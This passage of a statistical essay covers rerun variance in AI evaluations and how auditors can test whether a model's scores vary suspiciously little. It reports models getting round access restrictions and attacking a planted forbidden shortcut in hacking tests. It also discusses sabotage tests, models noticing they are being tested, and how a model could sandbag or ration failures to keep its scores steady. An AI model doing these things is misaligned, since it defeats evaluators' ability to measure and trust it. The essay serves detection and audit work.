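Suppose a model refuses 175 of the 876 prompts 80% of the time and never changes its response to the rest. Over 20 runs, nearly all of the 175 will flip, which gives a flip rate of about 20%, close to Gemma 3's. Each of these prompts contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance of the number of refusals, for a total of 28. The standard deviation is therefore √28 ≈ 5.3 prompts, or only 0.6 percentage points of the score.

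In each run, the model grants about 35 of the 175 requests, but it grants a different set each time. Between two runs, the outcome changes for about 56 requests, roughly 28 in each direction. The model therefore looks very inconsistent when two runs are compared item by item, even though the highest and lowest scores across five runs differ by about 1.4 points.

Larsen's figures imply a spread of about this size. Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label. With two possible labels, the corrected estimate of the prompt's variance can never exceed one minus the index. For example, if 18 of 20 responses are refusals, the index is 0.9 and the variance estimate is (20/19) × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.095, just under the limit of 0.1.

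With partial compliance counted as compliance, the mean index over the four models was 0.968, so the average variance per prompt is at most 0.032. Over 876 prompts, the standard deviation of the score between reruns is therefore at most √(0.032/876), or 0.6 points. The models refused 83% of the time on average, and at that rate the binomial null predicts a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Rerun variance is thus less than a quarter of the binomial variance, while for tests of correctness Wang typically found about half. Larsen's average mixes four temperatures, but the limit on the standard deviation is only 0.9 points even for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, which had the highest flip rate in the table.

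A refusal score that stays within a point or two over several runs is therefore normal for these models. Larger models may behave differently. Larsen tested only direct requests, without jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals). Jailbreaks might increase the number of prompts that a model refuses in some runs but not in others. But if a model refuses nearly everything, its score can't vary much.

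A model with a steady safety score can still comply when a user repeats a harmful request. Larsen found at least one fully compliant response in 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. For the median of these 454, a user would need about two attempts to get full compliance.

### Agentic tests with few attempts

Long agentic tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often make only a few attempts at each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model has to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous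 AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

The success rate doubled from 3 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, but the 95% Wilson intervals are very wide, at 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would appear in about 26% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI has other evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one could not complete it.

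With a single task, differences in item difficulty can't lower the variance, so the binomial null is exact if the attempts are independent. For ten attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, it predicts a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points. Ties are still common because only 11 results are possible, and two such sets of attempts will have the same number of successes about 19% of the time. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint both solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and this tie needs no special explanation.

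The number of steps completed in an attempt gives more detail than whether it succeeded. The first Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A model that gets stuck early also misses the later steps, so a null model for these averages should treat each attempt's total as one observation rather than treat the steps as independent items.

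AISI's chart of these results shades a band from the worst run to the best, which tends to widen with the number of runs. For normally distributed results, the band's width averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs, 3.1 with ten and 3.5 with fifteen. Some models in the chart have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so their bands would narrow by about a third at that point even if the standard deviation between runs stayed the same. Anyone using the bands to judge whether a model is unusually steady has to allow for the number of runs.

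When agentic tasks are shorter, evaluators can more easily repeat a whole test. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports four trials of each of 50 tasks with three models. It measures how much a model's results vary between trials by calculating the variance of each task's four outcomes and averaging over tasks. This is close to the variance used in an item-level null, but the calculation divides by four instead of three, so the published variances have to be multiplied by 4/3 before they are used to judge reruns. The paper's confidence intervals pool the trials, which makes them too wide for claims about reruns of these 50 tasks and too narrow for claims about new tasks.

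### Tests of sabotage and other misbehaviour

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants.

In this design, another model (also Claude Sonnet 4.5) runs the test. It follows a written scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Each run produces a new conversation, so part of the rerun variance comes from the model that runs the test. To isolate the tested model's own randomness, an evaluator would have to save a conversation up to some point and sample the next response many times.

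The model that runs the test can also roll a conversation back and try another approach, often after the tested model refuses or mentions that it may be in a test. A single run can then have several branches, so Souly and colleagues report three scores: whether the behaviour occurred on the last branch, whether it occurred on any branch, and the average over branches.

The choice of score affects the variance. Suppose a model mentions being tested on 30% of branches, and the conversation is rolled back each time this happens, up to twice. The behaviour then occurs on some branch in 30% of runs, but on the last branch in only 2.7%, because it must happen three times in a row. With 100 equally difficult scenarios, the standard deviation is 4.6 points for the any-branch score and 1.6 for the last-branch score. An auditor who compared one model's last-branch scores with another's any-branch scores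 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first model's scores were suspiciously steady.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models. A language model grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers checked a subset of them and found only false alarms. The result therefore depends on human review, and repeating the test properly would mean repeating the review. Zero confirmed cases also don't show how much a non-zero rate would vary between runs.

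Mentions of testing were much more common. Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. At rates like Sonnet's, a score from 100 independent conversations could have a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points, so unusually low variance would be much easier to detect in such measures than in refusal scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports mid-range rates of misbehaviour. In one test, a model doing an office task hits a warning or restriction, such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 64% of rollouts (single attempts at a task) and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the test software. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

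Rerun variance hardly matters for the first comparison, because a gap of 45 points would be about five standard deviations even with only 50 independent rollouts per model. Rerun variance would matter to an auditor checking whether several runs at about 19% were too similar, who would need the number of scenarios and the results for each one.

### What outsiders can calculate from published results

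An outsider can build the binomial null from a failure rate and the number of independent trials, but this gives only an upper limit on the variance between reruns. If Astra's 19% failure rate came from 100 scenarios, each run once, the standard deviation between reruns could be anywhere from zero to 3.9 percentage points. With 1,000 scenarios, the maximum would be 1.2 points.

OpenAI reports the result as a percentage of rollouts, which doesn't reveal the number of trials. Rounded percentages sometimes imply a minimum. For example, a table of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces gives one rate for Sol as 0.2%, and a single failure can round to that figure only if there were at least 400 trials. The table also gives separate rates for several types of harm. These reflect some of the difference between easy and hard items, so they would narrow the estimate of run-to-run variance if outsiders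 knew how many trials each type had.

Readers can sometimes work out the number of trials from error bars too. OpenAI, for example, gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks. If an interval comes from the standard binomial formula, a rate of 90% with an interval of three points either side implies about 384 trials. This calculation doesn't work if the developer used a clustered or bootstrap interval, and it never shows how the failures were distributed over the items.

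Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, used about 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the audit as covering thousands. If each of 2,000 scenarios ran once and 2% showed misbehaviour, the binomial standard deviation of the misbehaviour rate would be about 0.3 percentage points. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model's election integrity results slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether the margin accounts for variation from new questions, reruns or both.

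Differences between one model's scores in successive system cards mix run-to-run variance with changes to the model and the test, so comparing them can't replace rerunning the evaluation. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that its graders, policies and datasets also change.

An item-level null requires more than these headline figures. Larsen has released code and data, so anyone can calculate one for the four open models. Developers may be reluctant to publish item-level results for tests they want to keep secret, but for the variance of the score they would only need to publish two averages. Suppose attack i has a probability qᵢ of succeeding on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts is 2qᵢ − qᵢ². Subtracting the chance of success on one attempt leaves qᵢ − qᵢ², which equals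 qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), the attack's contribution to rerun variance. For N attacks, this gives

rerun variance = (success rate within two attempts − success rate on one attempt) / N

If 5% of 1,000 attacks succeed on one attempt and 7% within two, the standard deviation of the one-attempt score is the square root of 0.02/1,000, or 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.69 under the binomial null.

OpenAI publishes attack success rates over repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, and estimated the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. This rate alone doesn't determine how much the one-attempt score varies between runs. If every attack had a 0.6% chance of succeeding on each attempt, Astra's 15-attempt rate would be 8.5%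 and its one-attempt score would vary by about 0.2 points. The 15-attempt rate would also be 8.5% if that share of the attacks always succeeded and the rest always failed, but then the one-attempt score would never change. Publishing a two-attempt rate as well would let outsiders calculate the variance directly.

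## Testing whether a set of runs varies too little

An auditor who calls a model's runs "too consistent" may mean any of three things. The total scores may vary less than the flips of individual items imply. The items may flip less often than they do for similar models. Or the score may stay the same when the evaluator rewords the prompts, even though rewording changes other models' scores. These claims need different tests, because one can be true while the others are false. For example, a model that deliberately fails the same 50 items in every run has fewer flips than an honest model might have, but its totals vary as much as the remaining flips imply.

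### Comparing run totals with item flips

To compare totals with flips, the auditor calculates the item-level null from the suspect model's own runs. No comparison set is necessary, since the question is only whether the totals match the flips. OpenStax's *Test of a Single Variance* gives the standard statistic for comparing an observed variance with an expected one:

(K − 1) × s² / σ₀²

Here K is the number of runs, s² is the observed variance of their totals and σ₀² is the variance the null predicts. If the null is right and the totals are roughly normally distributed, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is K − 1, so a value far below that suggests the totals vary too little. A lower-tail test at the 5% level flags a set of runs if the statistic is below the 5th percentile of that distribution.

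In the earlier 200-item example, a model always passes 170 items, always fails 10 and passes the other 20 half the time, so the number of passes should have a variance of 5. Suppose ten runs give 179, 181, 180, 182, 180, 179, 181, 180, 178 and 180 passes. The squared distances from the mean of 180 add up to 12, so the statistic is 12/5, or 2.4. For nine degrees of freedom, Wessa's *Lower-tail critical values of the χ²-distribution with ν degrees of freedom* (2026) gives critical values of 3.325 at the 5% level and 2.088 at the 1% level. The test therefore flags these runs at 5% but not at 1%. The probability of a value this low is about 1.7%.

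If the auditor estimates σ₀² from the same runs with the corrected formula, which includes the factor K/(K − 1), the statistic is Cochran's Q. Statisticians normally use Cochran's Q to test whether several treatments have different success rates, so software usually reports the probability of a value at least as high as the one observed. An auditor testing for too little variation needs the probability of a value at least as low.

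*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used Cochran's Q to look for differences between five runs of each of 14 models. Summed over the models, Q was 42.7, against an expected value of 56. The run totals varied 24% less than the flips imply, but a sum this low would occur by chance about 10% of the time. With a second prompt, the sum was 53.8. There was little reason to expect a shortfall, because all the requests for one model and prompt went to the provider in a single batch, and requests with the same run number had nothing else in common. The result is therefore more a check of how the statistic behaves on independent answers than evidence about the models.

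### Simulating the test

The chi-squared distribution approximates the sample variance poorly when few items vary. Suppose an auditor knows from earlier runs that a model always refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and refuses each of the other five with a probability of 95%. Five new runs will all have the same score about 28% of the time. The observed variance is then zero, which is below any critical value, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 28%.

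A simulation avoids this problem. The program randomly shuffles each item's passes and failures among the runs, separately from the other items, then recalculates the run totals and their variance. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the totals would vary if the same flips had occurred independently. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the variance is no higher than in the real runs. Drawing new outcomes from the estimated pass probabilities instead would bias the null variance downward, which shuffling avoids by keeping each item's number of passes unchanged.

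Shuffling also shows that a steady score can mean little when few items flip. Suppose each of five runs contains exactly one failure, on a different item each time. The score never changes, but 3.8% of shuffles also give every run the same score. If no item flips, every shuffle is identical to the real runs, so the test cannot show whether they vary too little. The auditor can then only check whether items flip more often in similar models.

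### False alarms and power

With few runs, the observed variance has to be far below the null variance before the test flags it, because the variance of a few scores is often low by chance. The thresholds in the table are Wessa's 5% critical values divided by the degrees of freedom. The other columns assume normally distributed totals. The last column shows the results if the auditor of the 200-item test uses the binomial null, which predicts a variance of 18 instead of 5.

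| Runs | Flagged if the variance is below this share of the null | Chance of flagging a model whose variance is half the null | Chance of flagging the honest 200-item model under the binomial null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% | 37% |
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 78% |
| 20 | 53% | 62% | 99% |
| 50 | 69% | 96% | almost 100% |

Under the binomial null with ten runs, the threshold is 37% of 18, or about 6.7. The honest model's true variance is only 5, so most sets of ten runs look suspicious. More runs make false alarms more frequent, because the binomial null is wrong for this model and the test becomes more likely to reject it. Wang's rule of thumb, half the binomial variance, would still flag the model about 26% of the time with ten runs. Only a null built from the item results keeps the false-alarm rate near 5%.

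Even with the right null, the test has little power at the usual number of runs. Five runs would detect a halved variance only 16% of the time, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that the variance is normal. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 30 runs. Larger reductions are easier to detect, and ten runs would catch a drop to a quarter of the null variance 85% of the time.

An auditor can gain power by combining several models or tests, summing their statistics and their degrees of freedom. With 56 degrees of freedom, as in the 14-model analysis, the threshold is 71% of the null variance, and the test would detect a halved variance about 98% of the time if all 14 models shared it. If only one model had unusually steady totals, the combined test would probably miss it.

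### Why separate requests rule out rationing

Total scores can vary less than the flips on individual items imply only if the covariances between items have a negative sum. Passes on some items must then tend to occur with failures on others, as they would if a model controlled its number of failures to reach a target score.

A model cannot ration failures if each item arrives in a separate request, the software samples each answer independently, and nothing carries over between requests. When it answers item 80, it has no information about how it answered the previous 79. It could still underperform, for example by failing every chemistry question, failing each item with probability one half, or choosing which items to fail based on their wording. All of these change the pass probabilities, and some eliminate flips, but none makes one item's outcome depend on another's. The totals would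 therefore still vary as much as the item-level null predicts.

A shortfall in variance on this test therefore suggests a cause outside the model's answers to single items, such as selection of runs. If a team makes 20 runs and reports only the ten with the middle scores, the reported totals have about a sixth of the original variance, while individual items switch between right and wrong almost as often as before. A team could do this without intending to deceive anyone, for instance by discarding runs with odd scores because it assumes something went wrong.

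The test pipeline can have a similar effect. Some graders compare responses with each other instead of judging each one separately. If a grader always marks the ten worst responses in a run as failures, every run has ten failures, whatever the model does.

Rationing becomes possible if the items share a conversation, a memory or a set of files, and the model need not keep a deliberate count. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) asked language models to write out sequences of coin tosses. In sequences from GPT-4 and Gemma, each toss had a strong negative correlation with the one before, because the models alternated between heads and tails too often. People make the same mistake, though less strongly. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may alternate less. A model that guessed at a series of true/false questions in one conversation might alternate in the same way. If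 the correlation between outcomes k items apart is (−1/3)^k, the variance of a long total is about half what it would be if the outcomes were independent.

An auditor can test for shared memory directly. LatticeFlow, a company that offers checks for AI agents, plants a secret in one session and looks for it in the next. It scores memory and files separately, since a file may still be available in the next session even if the conversation is not. If nothing carries over, rationing is a much less plausible explanation for a shortfall.

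### When a setting moves items in opposite directions

Separate requests can still produce negative covariances if all the items in a run share a setting that helps on some and hurts on others. Suppose the 20 uncertain items each have two options, and the model always picks the first option when it doesn't know the answer. The program keeps the original option order in some runs and reverses it for every item in the others. If the right answer originally comes first on ten of the items, the model passes exactly ten in every run. Over an equal number of runs with each order, each of the 20 items passes half the time. The item-level null therefore predicts a variance of 5, but the observed variance is 0 because the total is the same in every run.

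This model's totals are perfectly steady because of how the test program interacts with its position bias, not because the model is concealing anything. Position bias is common in models that conceal nothing. The same could happen if a provider split the runs between two versions of a model with the same average score but different strengths.

A shared random seed can also act as such a setting. Many test programs use the same seed for every request in a run and change it only between runs. On multiple-choice items with one-letter answers, the same random number may then determine every answer, which makes the answers correlated across items. The program should derive a separate seed for each item in each run.

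The auditor can check for a setting of this kind by grouping the runs by each logged setting in turn and repeating the test within each group. In the example with reversed options, none of the 20 items flips among runs that share an order, so the apparent shortfall disappears.

Differences between runs in settings that move all items in the same direction add variance, which can hide a real shortfall. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that the computing resources available to the test environment changed Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous setups. In the 200-item example, the score should have a variance of 1.25 squared points. If rationing halved that, infrastructure differences with a standard deviation of 0.8 points would bring it back to about 1.25. The auditor should therefore keep the infrastructure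 constant before treating a normal variance as reassuring.

### Comparing flips with those of similar models

Judging whether a model has too few flips requires a comparison set. The simplest measure is the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) over all items, multiplied by K/(K − 1). Unlike the flip rate, its expected value does not depend on the number of runs.

No formula predicts how much an honest model should flip, so the auditor ranks the suspect within the comparison set:

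1. Calculate the measure for the suspect and for each of n comparison models, on the same items and with the same settings.
2. Count the comparison models whose value is as low as the suspect's or lower.
3. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.

The result is an empirical percentile. If the suspect model is another honest model of the same kind, it has at most a 5% chance of getting a percentile of 5% or less. A percentile that low requires at least 19 comparison models. With fewer, even a suspect model that varies less than all of them gets a percentile above 5%. Most published comparisons include fewer than 19 models.

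The item results from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* show how much ordinary models can differ. Five of its models scored between 48% and 60% on the same 99 programming problems under both a detailed prompt and a minimal one. The single-run standard deviations below come from the paper's item-level variances.

| Model | Score, detailed prompt | Rerun standard deviation, detailed prompt | Score, minimal prompt | Rerun standard deviation, minimal prompt |
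|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 2.3 points | 59.8% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.0% | 2.0 points | 59.4% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 3.0 points | 48.3% | 2.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 2.1 points | 51.9% | 1.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 2.6 points | 48.1% | 2.3 points |

With the detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same score, but Gemini's rerun variance was twice as large. With the minimal prompt, Sonnet had clearly the lowest spread of the five models. That alone is weak evidence that its runs vary too little, because with four comparison models the lowest possible percentile is 20%. Sonnet's rerun variance also differed by a factor of two between the prompts, although the paper's 95% intervals for the two values overlap.

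### What the comparison models must share with the suspect

The comparison models should have scores close to the suspect model's. The common shortcut of dividing each model's rerun variance by p(1 − p), the binomial variance for its score, would not have made models with different scores comparable on the programming problems. With the detailed prompt, the three models that scored between 31% and 42% had only 5% to 13% of the binomial variance, compared with 17% to 35% for the five models in the table. A low-scoring model with genuine runs would therefore appear to vary too little next to those five.

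The runs should also use the same benchmark. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) studied how much results on multiple-choice items change between training seeds. The models' accuracy explained part of the difference between benchmarks, and how close the wrong options were to the right one explained some of the rest. On HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, the wrong options are deliberately plausible, so small changes between seeds often reversed the model's choice. The study compared separately trained models, but near ties between options should also matter for reruns of the same model when sampling can decide between them.

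An auditor therefore needs separate results for the test in question, because averages over several tests are poor comparison data. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) publishes a measure called Run Noise, which standardises scores and averages their variance within each benchmark. Across models, Run Noise correlated at only 0.42 with the standard deviation between runs, because a few very noisy results dominated it, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions.

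Temperature also has to match, since models flip more between runs at higher temperatures, but equal settings are sometimes impossible. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, most models ran with a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p sampling restriction. The Claude models ran with only the temperature setting, because Anthropic's interface rejects requests with both, and they also had to return their code through a tool call. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither setting, so the paper left it out of the pooled results. Such differences may explain part of the gap between Sonnet and Gemini.

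The grader can also cause flips. The programming website that judged the solutions imposes time limits, and 7.3% of the runs exceeded them. The same code can finish in time on one submission and not on another, so models that write slow code may flip more for reasons unrelated to sampling, and a suspect set of runs graded under looser limits would appear to vary less.

Related models give less information than the same number of unrelated models. Five sizes of one model family share much of their training data and often the same provider, so they may all flip unusually often or unusually rarely. If a comparison set contains 20 models from four families, the auditor should also report where the suspect ranks among the four family averages.

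### If comparison models conceal too

The percentile assumes that every comparison model is honest, which the auditor cannot verify. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that outliers in the reference data usually make conformal p-values, which are empirical percentiles of the same kind, too high. The false-alarm rate then falls below its nominal level, but the test misses more real outliers.

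Suppose a suspect flips less than every honest model in a set of 39. If all 39 are honest, the suspect's percentile is 1/40, or 2.5%. If two of the 39 are concealing something and flip even less than the suspect, its percentile is 3/40, or 7.5%, and it passes at the 5% level. This risk is greatest when the set includes earlier versions of the suspect, since they may share whatever behaviour the auditor is looking for.

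The paper's result depends on outliers having more extreme values than honest cases. If concealing models instead failed items at random, their item results would flip between runs more often than those of honest models. Including some concealing models in the comparison set would then make an honest suspect look unusually steady, and false alarms would become more common.

Removing the steadiest models from the comparison set lowers the percentile of any steady suspect, whether or not its results are honest, so it is not a safe remedy. An auditor who doubts particular models should report the percentile with and without them, and should select those models for a reason other than their low flip rates.

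### Testing whether the score resists changes

A score may also be suspicious if it stays the same under changes that move other models' scores. The evaluator tests this with a crossed design, estimating how much the total score moves when the wording or format changes, after subtracting rerun noise. The auditor then ranks this estimate within a comparison set, as before.

The subtraction keeps ordinary steadiness between reruns from counting as resistance to changes. It sometimes gives a negative estimate, which the auditor should keep, because replacing negative values with zero would create many ties among models that hardly respond to the changes.

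The chosen changes have to shift most comparison models' scores by more than the noise. The two prompts in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* would fail this requirement. Among the 14 models in its main analysis, the median score change between the detailed and minimal prompts was 0.8 points. GPT-4.1's score changed by 0.2 points, but sampling alone gives the difference between its two five-run averages a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It is therefore normal for a score to stay the same between these prompts.

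Three of the 14 models' scores did move by more than three standard deviations of that kind of noise. Two were Gemini models that lost more than 5 points. The third was Qwen-Turbo, which lost 3.6 points, about five times its standard deviation of 0.7. Qwen-Turbo also had the lowest rerun variance of all the models with both prompts. Its flips made it the most suspicious model in the study, even though its response to the prompt was among the least suspicious. According to the paper, only Qwen-Turbo came near the pattern that stored responses would produce.

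Prompt changes with larger effects on scores make a better test. In *Brittlebench*, padding sharply lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score but paraphrasing did not, so only padding would be informative in an audit of a similar model. Stronger models' scores generally moved less, so the audited model also has to be compared with models of similar ability, which is a problem if it is suspected of hiding its ability.

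Unlike rationing, resistance to changes does not require memory between items. Suppose a model could pass 90% of the items in their usual format and 80% in a harder one. If it deliberately fails half of the items it could pass, it scores 45% and 40%, a drop of 5 points instead of 10. The smaller drop alone would be hard to notice, because honest models with a score of 45% may also lose 5 points. To keep its score at 45% in both formats, the model would have to judge how hard each item is for it and deliberately fail less often in the harder format.

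### Multiple tests and fixing the plan in advance

If an auditor applies a 5% test to 20 safety evaluations of an honest model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Jais 3* reports a standard deviation from three runs for each model on each benchmark. About five in every 100 such results would fall below the 5% threshold by chance, even if the null model for each were exactly right.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 50 tests has to reach the 0.1% level. By Wessa's critical values, ten runs reach that level only if their variance is below 13% of the null variance, and the test would detect a halved variance just over 1% of the time. With 50 runs, the cutoff rises to 49% of the null variance and the chance of detection to about 48%. With empirical percentiles, the correction requires an impractically large comparison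 set. Each of 20 tests has to reach the 0.25% level, which takes at least 399 comparison models.

Adding the test statistics together is often better if the auditor suspects the same behaviour in every evaluation. Eleven evaluations with ten runs each have 99 degrees of freedom together. The combined test flags the set if the variances average less than 78% of their null values, and it would almost always detect a halving of the variance in every evaluation. It cannot show which evaluations are responsible, and an evaluation with extra noise in its totals could hide low variance in the others.

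Such corrections count only the tests the auditor reports. An auditor who tries the flip rate, the item variance and the range of scores, each with two comparison sets, has run six tests on one evaluation. The auditor may also choose among scoring rules. In Larsen's refusal data, counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average flip rate by more than half, and such a choice could also change a suspect's rank.

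The auditor should write down the plan before seeing any scores from the suspect model. The plan should state the number of runs, the measure and its null, the comparison models or a rule for choosing them (such as all models within five points of the suspect model's score), the significance level and the treatment of unreadable answers. It also needs a score-independent rule for discarding failed runs, because discarding unusual scores reduces the variance. The number of runs has to stay fixed, because adding runs until the result becomes significant would raise the false-alarm rate.

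Someone often first suspects that runs vary too little after noticing that several published scores are nearly identical. Those scores cannot be used to test the suspicion, because nobody would have proposed the test if the scores had looked ordinary. The auditor can use them to choose the measure and estimate how many new runs are needed, but should calculate the p-value only from the new runs.

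## Checking the ordinary causes of low variance

Software faults, reporting choices, near-perfect scores and ordinary training can all make a model's runs vary less than a null model predicts. An auditor can rule out most of these causes by reading the logs or sending a few hundred extra requests.

### Faults and choices in the test pipeline

A response cache stores the answer to a request and returns it when the same request arrives again. Every run after the first is a copy, so the rerun variance is zero. In the log, cached responses arrive almost instantly, however long they are. A cache normally matches the whole request, so changing a setting that doesn't affect the answer, such as raising a generous length limit by one token, should produce a new response. Reusing stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt doesn't remove variance, because the model still samples a new response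 each time.

Identical texts are suspicious only if they are long. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. They found values as low as 1.2 at the start of some chat models' responses. If the branching factor stayed at 1.2, a typical ten-token refusal would have a probability of about 1 in 6, so repeats would be common, but a typical 100-token response would have a probability of about 1 in 80 million.

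Reusing a seed also produces copies, but they take the normal time to generate. Partial reuse is harder to notice. Suppose ten reported runs are really five runs that each appear twice. Their variance is only 11% too low on average, but the test treats them as ten independent runs. With a known null variance, the lower-tail test would flag an honest model about 20% of the time instead of 5%. Comparing the texts of every pair of runs reveals the copies.

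Greedy decoding usually leaves some variation between runs because the load on a server changes. According to Thinking Machines, though, a server that processes exactly the same requests gives the same answers. An evaluator who sends the same batches in the same order to an otherwise idle machine can therefore get identical runs without special software. To check, the auditor repeats some items at the temperature used for the comparison models and sees whether any results change.

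Averaging several answers per item also lowers the rerun variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a science test. They averaged groups of up to 32 answers, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size. The log should include the number of answers per item, and the auditor divides the null variance by that number. Outsiders can sometimes detect averaging from the score alone. On a 200-item test with one pass/fail answer per item, every score is a multiple of 0.5%, so a score of 71.3% implies averaging, partial credit or missing items.

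Teams can also reduce variance by discarding runs or repeating single requests. If a program retries each failed request once, an item with a 10% chance of failure fails only 1% of the time, and its variance falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. Gaps in the run numbers are one sign of discarded results. A better check is to compare the number of requests in the log with the number on the provider's bill.

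Some providers use a refusal filter, a separate classifier that blocks certain requests before they reach the model. The test sends the same text in every run, so a deterministic filter makes the same decision every time, whatever the model would have done. Its refusals tend to share the same wording, arrive quickly and use no output tokens. If the provider can't switch the filter off for the test, the auditor should leave out the blocked items and recalculate both the observed variance and the null. Any conclusion then applies only to the prompts that reached the model.

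A coarse label can hide real variation in the responses. A model may refuse in different ways, or with more or less detail, and still get the same label every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents, which chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. To check for this, the auditor can regrade the saved responses on a finer scale and see whether the new scores vary as much as the comparison models' do.

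### Scores at the ceiling

Suppose a model refuses all 500 harmful prompts in each of ten runs. The observed variance and the null variance estimated from those runs are both zero, so a lower-tail test has no power.

Observing no failures in 5,000 independent responses does put an upper limit on the model's average failure rate. If that rate were q, the chance of no failures would be at most (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰. This bound equals 5% when q is 0.06%, so the 95% upper limit is 0.06%. The limit also holds if some prompts are riskier than others, because unequal failure rates with the same average make zero failures less likely.

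For any single prompt, the limit is much weaker. Ten refusals rule out only a failure rate above about 26%, so the model could still comply with one of the 500 requests a quarter of the time. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. If nine of the ten runs were cached copies of the first, only 500 responses would count, and the limit on the average rate would rise to 0.6%.

A clean record isn't evidence for or against concealment, because a model that refuses harmful requests everywhere would produce one, and so would a model that refuses them only when it recognises a test. Comparison models don't solve this problem. If they averaged more than three failures per 5,000 responses, a model with their failure rate would be unlikely to produce a clean record. But this would show only that the suspect model fails less often, and a safer model would also fail less often.

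The test has little power to detect low variance when there are only a few failures. Suppose seven prompts each fail once in ten runs. The totals vary least when all seven failures fall in different runs, but shuffling each prompt's results across runs produces this about 6% of the time, so the test cannot reach the 5% level however steady the scores are. With eight such prompts, it can reach that level only if all eight failures fall in different runs.

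For a usable test, the auditor has to add prompts that comparable models refuse only some of the time. Larsen's requests for copyrighted text would work for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How training makes answers more alike

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes the model's responses more alike. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the branching factor of Llama models two- to fivefold. Post-trained models are also less sensitive to sampling settings, because they have few plausible tokens for those settings to exclude.

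In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity at each post-training stage of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

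| Olmo 3 version | Fine-tuning on example responses | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Preference training uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good responses, such as correct final answers. The Think version was trained on reasoning from only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss of diversity. Switching off its reasoning did not restore the diversity.

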